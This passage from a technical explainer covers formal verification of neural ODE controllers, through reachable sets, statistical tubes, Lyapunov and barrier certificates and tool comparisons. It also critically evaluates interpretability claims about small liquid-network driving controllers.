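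## Formal verification of neural differential equation controllers

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every starting state in a chosen set. A flight test covers only the starting states that the team tried, so a controller that passes could still crash from a slightly different position. The proof can show that the closed loop never enters a forbidden region, for example that a car always keeps a safe distance from the one ahead, or that the state always settles at a target.

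Both kinds of proof need equations for the plant, because the network determines only the commands. Neither kind explains how the network works. The two controllers from the earlier example are wired differently but give identical commands, so they would pass the same safety proofs.

### One step of a reachable-set calculation

The reachable set contains all states that a system can enter from a given set of starting states within a given time. If this set does not overlap the forbidden region, the system is safe for that time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, explains that the calculation can run forwards or backwards in time. The forward calculation follows a worst-case set of starting states through time. The backward calculation starts from the forbidden region and finds the states that lead into it, so an operator learns which starting states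 are safe.

Computing the exact set is usually impractical, so verification tools compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set doesn't touch the forbidden region, neither does the exact set. If it does touch the region, the system may still be safe, but the tool hasn't proved it.

Take the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u with the policy u = −2x, and let x start anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The simplest method stores a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. The command lies between −2.2 and −1.8, so the rate x + u lies between 0.9 − 2.2 = −1.3 and 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. An Euler step of 0.1 gives the new limits

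0.9 + 0.1 × (−1.3) = 0.77  and  1.1 + 0.1 × (−0.7) = 1.03

The actual closed loop is dx/dt = −x, so the Euler step multiplies x by 0.9 and the states end between 0.81 and 0.99. The true interval has narrowed from 0.2 to 0.18, but the computed one has widened to 0.26 because the method combined the lowest state with the command for the highest state, a pair that never occurs. Each further step repeats this error, so after ten steps the computed interval is about 14 times as wide as at the start.

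A better method tracks the relation between state and command. It represents the state as x = 1 + 0.1e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The command is then −2 − 0.2e, the rate is −1 − 0.1e, and the step gives 0.9 + 0.09e, which has the correct range. With several state variables, each unknown adds a direction in which the set extends. The set is a zonotope, which in the plane is a polygon with parallel opposite sides.

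Neural networks also contain nonlinear functions, which the tool replaces with straight lines plus an allowance for the error. For example, tanh x stays within 0.0017 of the line 0.7599 + 0.42(x − 1) between 0.9 and 1.1, so the tool can write it as 0.7599 + 0.042e + 0.0017e′, where e′ is a second unknown. The solver's error needs an allowance too. The exact solution of dx/dt = −x takes 1.1 to 0.9953, slightly outside the range just computed. An Euler step of 0.1 is wrong by at most 0.0055 here, so raising the upper limit by that amount, to 0.9955, restores the guarantee that the range contains the exact solution.

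According to the survey, early tools computed only a box around the network's output and often had large errors. A later tool, Sherlock, approximates the network by a polynomial over the current range of inputs and so preserves the relation between state and command.

For networks built from the ReLU function, max(x, 0), the reachable set can be calculated exactly because the function consists of two straight pieces. But each unit whose input can have either sign doubles the number of cases, up to about a million for 20 units. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) represents all these cases together in a hybrid zonotope, and limits the complexity by replacing the ReLU graphs of some units with triangles that contain them. For inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5 at input 0, where the true output is 0.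 Using triangles for all such units makes the final set too large, so the method uses them only where they should enlarge it little.

### The wrapping effect

Each new unknown makes a zonotope more complicated, so tools simplify their sets from time to time. The crudest method replaces the set with a box that encloses it, and doing this repeatedly can make the computed bounds too loose to be useful.

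The frictionless oscillator dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x rotates the whole plane without stretching it. Suppose the starting states fill a small upright square. After 45 degrees the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. If the tool continues from this box and boxes the result again after another 45 degrees, the sides grow by √2 once more. A full turn takes eight such steps, so the final box has sides

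(√2)⁸ = 16

times as long as the original ones, although the true set has returned to exactly where it began. After two turns the factor is 256. Shorter steps make matters worse: with a new box every 10 degrees, the sides grow about 200-fold per turn.

Engineers call this the wrapping effect. Damping can offset it. If the true set shrinks by more than a factor of √2 in every eighth of a turn, the boxes shrink too.

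*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a calculation that can have this problem. It encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between flat upper and lower surfaces and combines these surfaces with the network in one optimisation problem, which it solves for the lowest and highest values of each state variable after a time step. Treating the plant and the network together prevents the method from pairing a state with the wrong command. But the result is still a box, and repeating the step can give a very coarse set.

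### Why no tool can always give an exact answer

Better set representations reduce these errors, but they cannot make every network easy to verify. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a ReLU network with only four units per layer can simulate any computer program when each output becomes the next input, as happens when a closed loop runs step by step. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, so none can decide for every such network whether some starting state in a box will ever reach a target box.

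Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable but still hard. If the problem's size grows in proportion to the number of steps, the question is NP-complete, so every known method needs exponentially growing computation in the worst case. If the limit is written as a number, so that a million steps takes seven digits, the question is NEXP-complete, and provably no method runs in time polynomial in the problem's size. Bournez and colleagues extend these results to discretised neural ODEs with five state variables.

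The networks shown to be hard to verify are built to imitate computers, and a trained controller that damps every disturbance may be much easier to verify. Still, the theorem shows that a narrow network is not necessarily easy to verify, so the small size of a controller like the 19-neuron one in the road test does not guarantee easy verification.

### Statistical tubes

A designer who can accept 99% confidence instead of certainty can follow sampled trajectories rather than sets. *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) starts with a ball of initial states and draws random points on its surface. The interior needs no samples, because the trajectory that strays farthest from the centre's trajectory always begins on the surface. A solver then computes where the centre and the samples are at time t. The program draws a ball of radius μm around the centre, where m is the distance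 from the centre to the farthest sample at that time and μ is slightly above 1. The balls for successive times form a tube.

The margin μ has to cover the points between the samples. For each sample, the program computes its distance d from the centre at time t and the factor λ by which the flow stretches small distances around it. It also estimates a bound Δ on how fast this factor varies from point to point. An initial state at distance r from the sample can then end up at most λr + Δr² farther out, so the sample covers a neighbourhood whose radius r satisfies

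λr + Δr² = μm − d

For example, let the initial ball have radius 0.25, with m = 0.5 and μ = 1.1. A sample with d = 0.45, λ = 2 and Δ = 10 covers a neighbourhood of radius 0.041, which in two dimensions is about a twentieth of the circle. The program keeps adding samples until the neighbourhoods contain the worst starting state with the required confidence.

Each ball is computed from the original set of starting states, not from the previous ball, so no wrapping occurs. The guarantee is weaker, though, because at 99% confidence up to one calculation in a hundred may produce a ball that is too small. The theorem also treats each time step separately. If errors at 100 steps were independent, confidence in the whole tube would be only 37%. All steps share the same samples, so their errors probably tend to occur together, which would make the real figure higher.

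The number of samples needed is another limit. In twelve dimensions, a neighbourhood of radius 0.041 covers less than a billionth of the surface of the same ball. Samples that end well inside the tube cover more, but Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their method also does not yet handle plants with random disturbances.

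### Run times and failures

Gruenbacher and colleagues compared GoTube with four deterministic tools, Flow*, CAPD, LRT and LRT-NG. In two of the tests, a continuous-time controller ran in a closed loop with a cart-pole. The controller was a CT-RNN in one test and an LTC in the other. Flow*, CAPD and LRT failed on both, even over horizons of 1 second for the CT-RNN and 0.35 seconds for the LTC. LRT-NG succeeded at these short horizons, but its sets grew without limit at a 10-second horizon. GoTube completed the 10 seconds at 95% confidence.

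At 1 second, GoTube's tube for the CT-RNN had less than a millionth of the volume of LRT-NG's. Volume exaggerates such differences in high dimensions. With twelve variables, a volume ratio of 4.4 million corresponds to a radius ratio of 3.6. On five classical systems without neural networks, the tools' results were much closer, and GoTube had the smallest or joint smallest tube on three. In the longest of these comparisons, on a simple car model, the other tools' tubes exploded after about 20 seconds, while GoTube reached 40 seconds using 20,000 samples and an hour of computation.

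A later comparison was less favourable to GoTube. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, developed a deterministic tool called NNVODE, which uses zonotopes for nonlinear neural ODEs. They gave each calculation a limit of two hours:

| Neural ODE | Horizon | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE | Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
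| Nonlinear spiral | 10 s | 106 s | 59 s | 47 s | Over 2 hours |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 s | 140 s | 28 s | 7.5 s | Over 2 hours |
| Controlled cart-pole | 0.1 s | 183 s | 3.2 s | 68 s | Over 2 hours |
| Controlled cart-pole | 2 s | 3,066 s | 36 s | 835 s | Over 2 hours |

GoTube also computed the largest sets in most cases. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out that they are not experts on every tool and tried only three to five settings for each, so better settings might change how the tools rank.

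The two studies are compatible. GoTube's developers did not test JuliaReach, the fastest tool on the cart-pole in the later study. That study started the cart-pole with an uncertainty of only 0.0001 and stopped at 2 seconds, before wrapping had much time to build up. Running JuliaReach on the 10-second cart-pole problems would show whether a deterministic tool can now do what only GoTube could do in 2022.

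Run time grows quickly as state variables are added. On a damped oscillator with two, three and four variables, NNVODE's fastest method took 34, 146 and 441 seconds, and the three more precise or adaptive methods all exceeded two hours with four variables. If each further variable tripled the time, a drone with twelve variables would take about a month. In a separate test on randomly generated networks, the number of variables in the differential equation affected run time far more than the number of inputs and outputs did.

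Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also verified a complete adaptive cruise control system with a neural controller. They used the same controller with three models of the plant: the original equations and two neural ODEs trained on simulated data, one linear and one nonlinear. They proved that the car kept a safe distance under all three models, and the reachable sets were similar. The proof took 15 seconds with the original equations, 0.9 seconds with the linear neural ODE and 999 seconds with the nonlinear one. A linear model is therefore the better choice for verification if it predicts the plant well enough.

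A team that compares its own tool with others may configure the rival tools poorly. A yearly competition reduces this risk. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers its latest round on neural control systems, and the report's co-authors include developers of several tools. In 2025, five tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The competition has concentrated on feedforward networks as feedback controllers, so its results may not carry over to controllers with a continuous hidden state.

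### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Reachable sets cover a limited time. A certificate is a function that proves a property for all time without following any trajectory. A Lyapunov function V proves that a closed loop dx/dt = f(x) settles at a target x*. It has to satisfy

V(x*) = 0,  V(x) > 0 for every other x,  dV/dt = ∇V · f(x) < 0

where ∇V is the vector of partial derivatives of V. The last condition involves only the state and the vector field there, so one can check it state by state without a solver. A stronger version, dV/dt ≤ −κV with a positive constant κ, also fixes the speed: V then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt).

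The conditions have to hold in a whole region, not just along one path. Take the closed loop dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x² and κ = 1. Then

dV/dt + V = −x² + 2x⁴

which is zero or negative as long as |x| is at most 0.707. Every trajectory that starts in this range stays in it and settles at 0. A trajectory that starts at 1.1 grows without limit. Testing the condition along the path from 0.5 would reveal no fault, because that path never leaves the good range. The true basin of attraction extends to 1, so this certificate is correct but covers only part of it.

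A barrier function h proves that a system stays out of a forbidden region. It is positive or zero in the permitted region and negative in the forbidden one, and in the permitted region it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. As h approaches zero, the condition allows it to fall only ever more slowly, so it never becomes negative. Suppose a vehicle with dx/dt = u must not pass a wall at x = 1. With h = 1 − x and α = 2, the condition becomes u ≤ 2(1 − x). At x = 0.9 the vehicle may move towards the wall at a speed of at most 0.2.

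A designer can place such a rule after any network as a filter that reduces commands above the limit, so the network itself needs no proof. However, the filter may override good commands. With α = 2, for example, it would slow the vehicle well before a skilled driver would brake. The filter also relies on the plant model and on a correct measurement of the state. *Lyapunov Neural ODE State-Feedback Control Policies* describes barrier functions as suitable for hard safety limits but potentially conservative, and uses a penalty instead.

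### A Lyapunov condition in the training loss

That paper's method, L-NODEC, tries to make a policy stable during training. The plant equations are known, and the designer chooses V as a weighted sum of squared distances from the target. Training simulates the closed loop from one starting state and adds up

max(0, dV/dt + κV)

at 500 moments along the trajectory. The term is zero where V falls fast enough and positive where it does not, and the adjoint method supplies the gradient.

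In the first test, the controller had to move an object from position 0 to position 1 within 1.5 seconds and bring it to rest by setting its acceleration. The baseline was the method of Sandoval and colleagues, which minimises the distance from the target over time. It overshot the target, whereas L-NODEC did not and used less acceleration on average (3.26 against 4.43 m/s²). In 100 runs from slightly different starting states, the baseline broke a speed limit of 2.8 m/s in 95% of runs and L-NODEC in none. The two policies reached the target from similarly sized sets of starting states. L-NODEC did worse than the baseline when the object was already moving quickly towards the target, and better when it was moving away.

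In the second test, a plasma device had to deliver a fixed dose of heat to a surface without heating it above 45 °C. L-NODEC averaged 46 seconds over 50 simulated treatments with different initial temperatures. The baseline averaged 67 seconds, or 96 seconds when its objective function depended only on the final state.

These are useful improvements in simulation, but they are not proofs of stability. The paper's theorem promises stability if the training loss is exactly zero, and in the first test it cannot be. There, V is the squared position error plus a millionth of the squared velocity. Its rate of change is

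dV/dt = 2(x₁ − 1)x₂ + 0.000002 x₂u

where x₁ is the position, x₂ the velocity and u the acceleration. The object starts at rest, so x₂ = 0 and dV/dt = 0 whatever the network does. With V = 1 and κ = 5, the loss at this moment is 5. A different V that includes the product of position error and velocity could avoid the problem. In the plasma test the dose can only rise, so the target is not a state where the plant can remain, and the simulated treatment simply ends when the dose is complete.

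The example with x³ shows that even a loss of zero would cover only one trajectory. The paper also derives a bound for perturbed starting states, but it falls as the perturbation grows, whereas a worst-case bound has to rise. The evidence for robustness therefore comes from the 100 perturbed runs and the 50 treatments, which sample only the neighbourhood of one starting state.

Proving the condition everywhere requires an extra step after training. If dV/dt + κV changes by at most L per unit of distance, checking the condition with a sufficient margin at a grid of points also covers the states in between. The grid becomes impractical when there are many variables. Alternatively, an optimisation program can search for a state that violates the condition. Designers add that state to the training set, retrain, and repeat the search until the program proves that no violations remain. Near the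 target, the margin vanishes because V and its rate of change both approach zero, so designers usually need a separate argument there, based on the Jacobian.

### Vector fields that are stable by construction

The designer can also write the equation so that no choice of weights violates the condition. Let f̂ be the output of an ordinary network. The corrected vector field

f = f̂ − ∇V max(0, ∇V · f̂ + κV) / |∇V|²

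removes just enough of f̂ to give dV/dt ≤ −κV at every state except the target, where the field has to be zero. For V = x² and κ = 1, suppose the network's output at x = 1 is +1, which points away from the target at 0. Then ∇V = 2, and the correction is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. The corrected rate is −0.5, so dV/dt = −1, exactly the permitted value. Where the network already satisfies the condition, the formula leaves it alone.

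The port-Hamiltonian controllers described earlier obtain a similar guarantee from the form of an energy equation. In its simplest version this is

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H

where H is the energy, J is a matrix whose contribution to the change in energy is always zero, and R is a matrix that can only remove energy. Training can shape H, J and R freely within these limits, and the energy still never rises.

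Such guarantees exclude some useful behaviour. If V is the squared distance from the target, the state must move closer at every moment. This rules out parallel parking, where the driver first has to pull past the space. Training V along with the network relaxes the restriction, but a system that always settles at one point still cannot have two resting places, nor can it walk, because a gait is a repeating cycle.

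The restriction can introduce an error into a learned plant model. The plant dx/dt = x − x³ from the earlier example settles at either 1 or −1, but a model that is stable by construction around 1 would predict that every state goes to 1. The guarantee would hold for the model but not for the plant. For a controller, the limitation is that the correction changes the whole vector field, while a motor affects only part of it. The force on a sliding block changes its velocity directly but its position only through the velocity, so the designer must find a V whose condition the available forces can meet.

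### From the model to the machine

These proofs hold for the equations given to the tool, which may differ from the real plant. For the plant dx/dt = x + u with the policy u = −x, a tool can correctly prove that the state never leaves its starting range, but as the earlier example showed, a small error in the growth rate can make the real state grow without limit. To account for such errors, the tool can check the policy against a range of growth rates. For rates from 1 to 1.2, the proof fails for u = −x but succeeds for u = −2x, because the state then shrinks at a rate of at least 0.8. For a learned plant, this approach requires knowing the size of the model's error at every state in the reachable set, but recorded data provide this only near the states they cover.

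A proof about the continuous equation may not apply to the program that runs on the machine, which uses a fixed time step and holds each command until the next one. GoTube computes its samples with an ordinary numerical solver, and its confidence level does not cover that solver's errors.

The verification software can also be wrong. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) describes a separate checker for reachable-set calculations based on Taylor models, which enclose a solution in a polynomial plus an error interval. The check is valid even if the program that produced the result has bugs. The checker uncovered bugs in two existing implementations that could make them accept false results. The method applies to polynomial equations over a limited time. A network of tanh units can be made polynomial by treating the output s of each unit as an additional variable with ds/dt = (1 −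 s²) dz/dt, where z is the unit's input. However, this adds variables, and the number of variables is already the main obstacle.

Controllers that use camera images are harder to verify. A proof for the lane-keeping controller from the road test would need an equation that gives the image for every position of the car, in every light and season, and no such equation exists. Tools can instead prove that small changes in the pixels leave the output unchanged. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested networks that recognise handwritten digits and contain a linear neural ODE. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels, far less than a change from summer to winter would alter a camera image. Their tool verified the largest convolutional network on all 50 images, but took 29 minutes per image on average.

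One way to avoid verifying a large network is to verify a smaller controller that acts after it. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) considers a policy that follows a given reference path. The method certifies a starting state if the computed sets stay in the safe region at every step and end inside the goal region. Such a certificate can limit the damage from a bad plan, but it does not establish whether the plan suits the task.

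A proof also covers only the property that engineers have written down. The cruise-control proof concerns the distance to the car ahead, so a controller could satisfy the property while stopping on a motorway or braking hard enough to injure a passenger. Engineers can add formulas for speed and braking once they have thought of these cases. For a laundry-folding robot, it is difficult even to express "fold the shirt without tearing it" as a set of joint angles and positions.

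## Inspecting single units of trained controllers

Formal proofs do not show how a network produces its commands. The inventors of liquid networks claim that their controllers are small enough for a person to work this out by inspecting each unit. Much of their evidence is recordings in which a unit's activity rises and falls with the steering or the car's position. Such recordings alone cannot show what the unit contributes to the commands.

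### A worm's touch circuit as a controller

The idea began with controllers copied from a real nervous system. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) used the circuit that makes the worm *C. elegans* move forwards or backwards when touched. They kept the circuit's wiring, which links nine classes of neurons, and trained only the properties of the neurons and connections. Training changed these properties at random and kept the changes that improved the result. In simulation, the circuit learned to balance a pole on a cart and to drive an underpowered car up a steep hill. It also parked a real rover after training in a simulator.

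The designers fixed the meaning of some neurons in advance. Each measured quantity drives two sensory neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. Each neuron's voltage rises from −70 millivolts when the quantity is zero to −20 millivolts when it reaches its largest magnitude on that neuron's side. If the pole leans to the positive side at half its maximum angle, the neuron PLM is at −45 millivolts and its partner AVM stays at −70. Motor neurons turn voltages into commands in the same way. Only the neurons in between need interpreting, and the fixed wiring rules out most of the coordinate changes that would leave a general network's behaviour the same.

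Lechner and colleagues interpreted these neurons by plotting their voltages during successful runs. On the pole task, one chain of neurons prevented falls to the left and another prevented falls to the right, while the command neurons AVA and AVB worked against each other. The same two neurons compete in the worm, where they control backward and forward movement. Some of this division probably comes from the design, because the controller used the worm's wiring and its two tilt sensors fed opposite sides of the circuit. On the hill task, AVA and AVB were not fully opposed.

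In the rover, the voltage of the neuron AVD was higher in right turns than in left turns, and Lechner and colleagues concluded that AVD had learned to control the turning phases. The same difference could appear if other neurons controlled the turns and AVD only received their signals. Holding AVD at a constant voltage during a turn would distinguish the two explanations.

### The claim about the 19 neurons

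*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* makes a similar claim for the lane-keeping car. Some of its figures use colour to show every neuron's output and time constant during a drive, and others plot the activity of 13 NCP cells and 64 LSTM cells against the steering output. Thirteen plots are easier to read than 64, but the designers chose both numbers, and an LSTM can also have 13 cells.

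In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), co-author Ramin Hasani says that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". He adds that larger deep learning models cannot be interpreted to this degree, and that the NCP's attention to the kerb and the horizon is unique among AI systems.

Saying that a neuron has a particular role in a left turn is a much stronger claim than saying that its activity follows a pattern. Someone who knows the neuron's role should be able to predict how the steering would change if the neuron were silenced, and an experiment should confirm the prediction. A plot of the drive coloured by the neuron's activity shows when the neuron is active, which is a useful starting point for such a prediction.

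### How a saliency map is made

Statements about a driving network's attention usually rest on saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of the input that supposedly matter most. One method, VisualBackProp, was developed for self-driving cars. It uses the activations of the convolutional network, whose layers contain many filters that each respond to a certain visual pattern:

1. At every position in a layer, average the activations of all filters. This gives one map per layer, and deeper layers have coarser maps.
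2. Enlarge the deepest map to the size of the map before it, and multiply the two position by position.
3. Repeat this with each earlier layer, and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Suppose the first layer's averages along a strip of four positions are 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the second layer has two positions with averages of 0.1 and 1.0. Enlarging the second layer's map to four positions gives 0.1, 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0. Multiplying the two maps position by position gives 0.02, 0.09, 0.80 and 0.10. The result highlights the third position, where both layers respond strongly.

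This calculation does not include the control neurons. Replacing all their weights with random numbers would make the car leave the road, but the map for a given image would stay the same. A bright kerb in such a map shows that the convolutional network responds to the kerb, but not that the steering depends on it. Methods that differentiate the steering command with respect to each pixel do include the control neurons, but they cover only very small changes to the image. A more direct test is to cover the kerb in the image and check whether the command changes.

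### Units that follow the steering

Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, used numerical measures instead of visual judgement. They trained nine types of recurrent network, three times each, to keep a car in its lane. Every network had 19 fully connected units that received input from a convolutional network. The types included the LSTM, the CT-RNN, the LTC and two versions of a newer design called the LRC. An LRC unit is an LTC unit with a second variable factor that speeds up or slows down all of the unit's changes.

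Each network drove one kilometre in simulated summer and winter conditions. Farsang and Grosu computed the absolute correlation between each unit's activity and the network's own steering output. They treat a high average as a sign of interpretability. The averages for the nine types ranged from 0.38 to 0.67 in summer and from 0.32 to 0.77 in winter.

They report that both LRCs correlated more than 1.5 times as well as the other models, but their figures do not support this. Three of the nine types reached a correlation of about 0.65 in summer, so at least one other type matched the LRCs. It was probably the LTC, whose activity they describe as similarly smooth. The next type reached 0.48, so the top three correlated only about 1.35 times as well. The spread around each average was between 0.24 and 0.32. If this is mainly variation between units, as seems likely, even the best networks contained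 units that followed the steering only weakly.

A high average is also a questionable goal. If all 19 units were copies of the steering command, the score would be 1, but we still wouldn't know how the network computed the command. Correlation also doesn't show which units matter. Suppose the command is A − B, where unit A carries the correct steering signal plus an error caused by glare, and unit B carries only the glare error. Subtracting B makes the command correct. If glare and correct steering vary independently, B has no correlation with the command, yet without B the command would include the glare error. A third unit that copies the command but has no outgoing connections would correlate perfectly with it, even though removing that unit would change nothing.

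Counting units also underestimates how much there is to explain. In one version of the LRC, every connection has its own trained activation curve, which makes 361 curves among 19 fully connected units. In the other, each unit has one curve for all its outgoing connections, which makes 19. Farsang and Grosu consider the version with separate curves the most interpretable, because its units followed the steering better in winter. They also found that giving the other network types enough units to match this version's number of parameters made them less interpretable, so they kept 19 units in each network and accepted unequal numbers of parameters.

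They also measured how stable the saliency maps are. They added random noise to the camera images, computed VisualBackProp maps with and without the noise, and compared them using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The LRC maps changed least. Stability is desirable in a controller that has to drive in poor conditions, but a stable map can still highlight irrelevant parts of the image. For example, a network that always responded to the same patch of sky would score close to 1.

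### Turning a unit's activity into rules

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, compare each unit's activity with the true physical state of the robot or car. They record both while the trained controller runs, then fit a decision tree for each unit. The tree predicts the unit's activity from the state using up to three yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether the car is more than 0.2 metres from the lane centre. Each path through the tree is a rule that describes a situation. Because the true state may be unavailable when the robot is in use, they also train a classifier that predicts the most likely rule from the unit's activity.

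One of their controllers is an NCP that brings a pendulum upright and holds it there. The tree for one of its four command units distinguishes anticlockwise motion, near-standstill and clockwise motion faster than 0.44. For clockwise motion, it also splits on the angle, at −1.31 and 1.44 radians from upright. The unit's response to a clockwise swing therefore depends on whether the pendulum is near the top or hanging down on one side or the other. A person can check this description against a plot of the whole state space, because the pendulum has only two state variables.

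Wang and colleagues assume that a network is easier to interpret if each unit has its own job. Their most informative score is the mutual-information gap. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a unit's activity reveals about whether a rule applies. For each rule, the score is

(information from the best unit − information from the second-best unit) / entropy of the rule

where the entropy is the number of bits needed to settle the question completely. The final score is the average over all rules. Suppose a rule applies half the time, so that its entropy is 1 bit. If one unit supplies 0.7 bits about it and the next best supplies 0.3, the gap is 0.4.

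Rules such as "moving forwards" and "moving forwards fast" can overlap, so the published formula first reduces the second unit's share by the part that its own top rule explains. But if this rule is the top rule for two identical units, the correction removes the second unit's entire share and the gap is 0.7 instead of 0. The score therefore does not reliably penalise units that duplicate each other.

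### Differences between architectures

The table gives the mutual-information gap for three tasks, with standard deviations over five training runs where the paper reports them. The running task uses a simulated robot that moves in a vertical plane, and the driving task uses camera images in a simulator built from real recordings.

| Network | Pendulum | Running | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.365 ± 0.052 | 0.216 ± 0.042 | 0.390 |
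| ODE-RNN | 0.306 ± 0.041 | 0.188 ± 0.029 | 0.159 |
| Fully connected | 0.301 ± 0.025 | 0.182 ± 0.013 | 0.135 |
| CfC | 0.289 ± 0.111 | 0.160 ± 0.019 | 0.139 |
| GRU (gated recurrent network) | 0.276 ± 0.062 | 0.183 ± 0.022 | 0.161 |
| LSTM | 0.230 ± 0.024 | 0.145 ± 0.025 | 0.195 |

The NCP has the highest score on every task. On the pendulum and in running, its lead is clear over the LSTM but not over the ODE-RNN. With five runs each, the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the ODE-RNN is about −0.01 to 0.13 on the pendulum and −0.02 to 0.08 in running. The lead in driving is much larger, but no spread is reported, and the drone experiments showed how much copies of the same network can differ. The ODE-RNN also failed to learn the driving task, covering only 42% of the distance without a crash, so its score there comes from a network that drives poorly.

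The results do not suggest that continuous time makes units easier to interpret. The ODE-RNN and the fully connected network, which has no memory or differential equation, score almost the same on the pendulum and running tasks. The CfC scores slightly lower than the fully connected network on both. As in the road test, the NCP differs from the other networks in both wiring and units, so testing a sparsely wired LSTM would show how much of the NCP's lead comes from the wiring.

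The ranking also depends on the decision trees' settings. Wang and colleagues repeated the pendulum analysis with different settings and describe the results as mostly consistent. But when each rule had to cover at least 20% of the data instead of 10%, the fully connected network overtook the NCP (0.380 against 0.343). With stronger pruning, the NCP's lead over the CfC fell to 0.01.

Wang and colleagues support the score by showing that networks with a larger gap tend to have fewer and shorter rules, which earlier research on people had linked to faster understanding. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap and the rule length come from the same trees. A unit unrelated to the measured state can also have a very short description, as did one command unit in the driving NCP, whose tree did not split at all. The score also does not measure how much a person has to read.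 A transformer that controlled the running robot scored 0.167 with 128 features, slightly higher than the ten-unit CfC.

### When the rules are wrong

A rule is useful during operation only if the classifier can identify it correctly from the unit's activity. Wang and colleagues measured how often the true state satisfied the conditions of the inferred rule. On the pendulum, it did so 47% of the time for the NCP and between 24% and 30% for the other networks. The NCP reached 59% in running and 60% in driving, where the GRU did slightly better at 62%. These values are low for a tool meant to tell an operator what the controller is responding to, given that a random guess about whether a pendulum leans left or right would be correct about half the time.

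The rules may also describe the recorded runs better than they describe the network. Suppose a controller always steers back to the lane centre, so in every recording a car to the right of the centre points left, and a car to the left points right. The activity of a unit that responds only to the car's direction then also tracks its position perfectly, and a tree might use either. If a gust pushes the car to the right and also turns it to the right, the two descriptions give different predictions, and the one based on position is wrong. This error could not have been found from the recordings, for the same reason that they leave a learned plant model undetermined in unvisited states.

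Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their trees use the state at a single moment, although a recurrent unit also depends on the past, and that they choose the state variables beforehand. In the driving task, the list contains speed, heading, road curvature and the car's position relative to the lane, so no tree could describe a unit that responds to shadows as a shadow detector.

### Removing units

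Unlike the studies based only on recorded activity, Wang and colleagues also removed each of the eight command units of the driving NCP in turn and measured how much of the route the car then covered without a crash. The units' rules had led them to suspect that three were unnecessary. Two of these responded mainly to the car's speed, and the third was the one whose tree did not split. With any one of these three removed, the car still covered 97% to 100% of the route. Removing any one of the other five reduced this to between 3% and 29%.

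This is the best evidence that the rules reveal something about how a controller works. If the researchers chose the three units before the test, a random choice would have had a 1 in 56 chance of doing as well. But they report the test for only one network on one task, and it confirms only that the five units are needed, not that they do what their rules suggest.

How a unit is removed can also matter. A unit whose activity is always 0.8 carries no information about the road, but if it contributes 0.4 to the steering command, setting it to zero would pull the steering permanently to one side and cause a crash. Holding the unit at its average value avoids this. A more specific test copies the unit's activity from a moment when the car is right of the centre into a moment when it is left of the centre. If the rule about position is correct, the steering should change in the predicted direction.

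Removing one unit at a time can also miss units that replace each other. If either of two units is enough to keep the car in its lane, removing either one alone has no effect, so both look unnecessary. Wang and colleagues also removed two of the three suspect units together and plotted the resulting drive. A simulator can test every pair in a small controller, since eight units form only 28 pairs and 19 units form 171, but this would be much harder for a network with thousands of units.

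A correlation is enough for some purposes. In the running robot, the activity of one command unit fell below −0.914 when the robot began to flip forwards. In the next step, the robot moved 33% further than at other times, but three steps later it moved 25% less. An engineer could use this unit as a warning signal whether or not it helps to cause the flip. They would need to check the warning on new terrain, where the correlation might not hold.

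### Can people predict the controller?

Wang and colleagues asked ten people to predict a controller's steering from a camera image and the rules inferred from the units' activity. The participants could choose the controller's actual steering angle, a random angle in the opposite direction, or "not sure."

| Controller | Correct answers | Answers in which the person did not reject the rules as unhelpful |
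|---|---|---|
| NCP | 64.8% ± 6.5 | 97.1% ± 7.8 |
| Other networks | 60.3% ± 5.3 | 81.4% ± 2.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the scores above 50% that the rules helped. But the image alone may show a bend in the road, from which a person can often guess whether the car will steer left or right. The study had no group that saw only the images, so it is unclear how much the rules added. The participants also found the NCP's rules much more helpful than the others, although they predicted only slightly better with them. Simple rules may therefore make people more confident than they should be. The researchers call this a minimal study and recommend more rigorous ones.

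Predicting failures would be a harder test. People need little knowledge of the controller to tell whether it will steer left or right on an ordinary road, because most competent controllers would steer the same way. People who had studied the rules could predict at which position, or in which light, the car would leave the road, and researchers could check their answers in the simulator.

### The camera network in front

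As with the 19-neuron car controller, understanding the control units would not explain the convolutional network, which passes on 1,280 features in Wang and colleagues' NCP. The rules connect the car's true position directly to the command units and leave out how the network estimates that position from the image.

If the convolutional network mistakes the edge of a shadow for the edge of the lane, a command unit may signal that a centered car is too far to the right, making the car steer left. Inspecting the unit would not reveal the cause, because the unit is responding normally to incorrect input. An engineer could find the error by moving an artificial shadow across the image while everything else stays fixed, and recording which features and command units respond.

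## Analysing the learned vector field and recovering formulas from it

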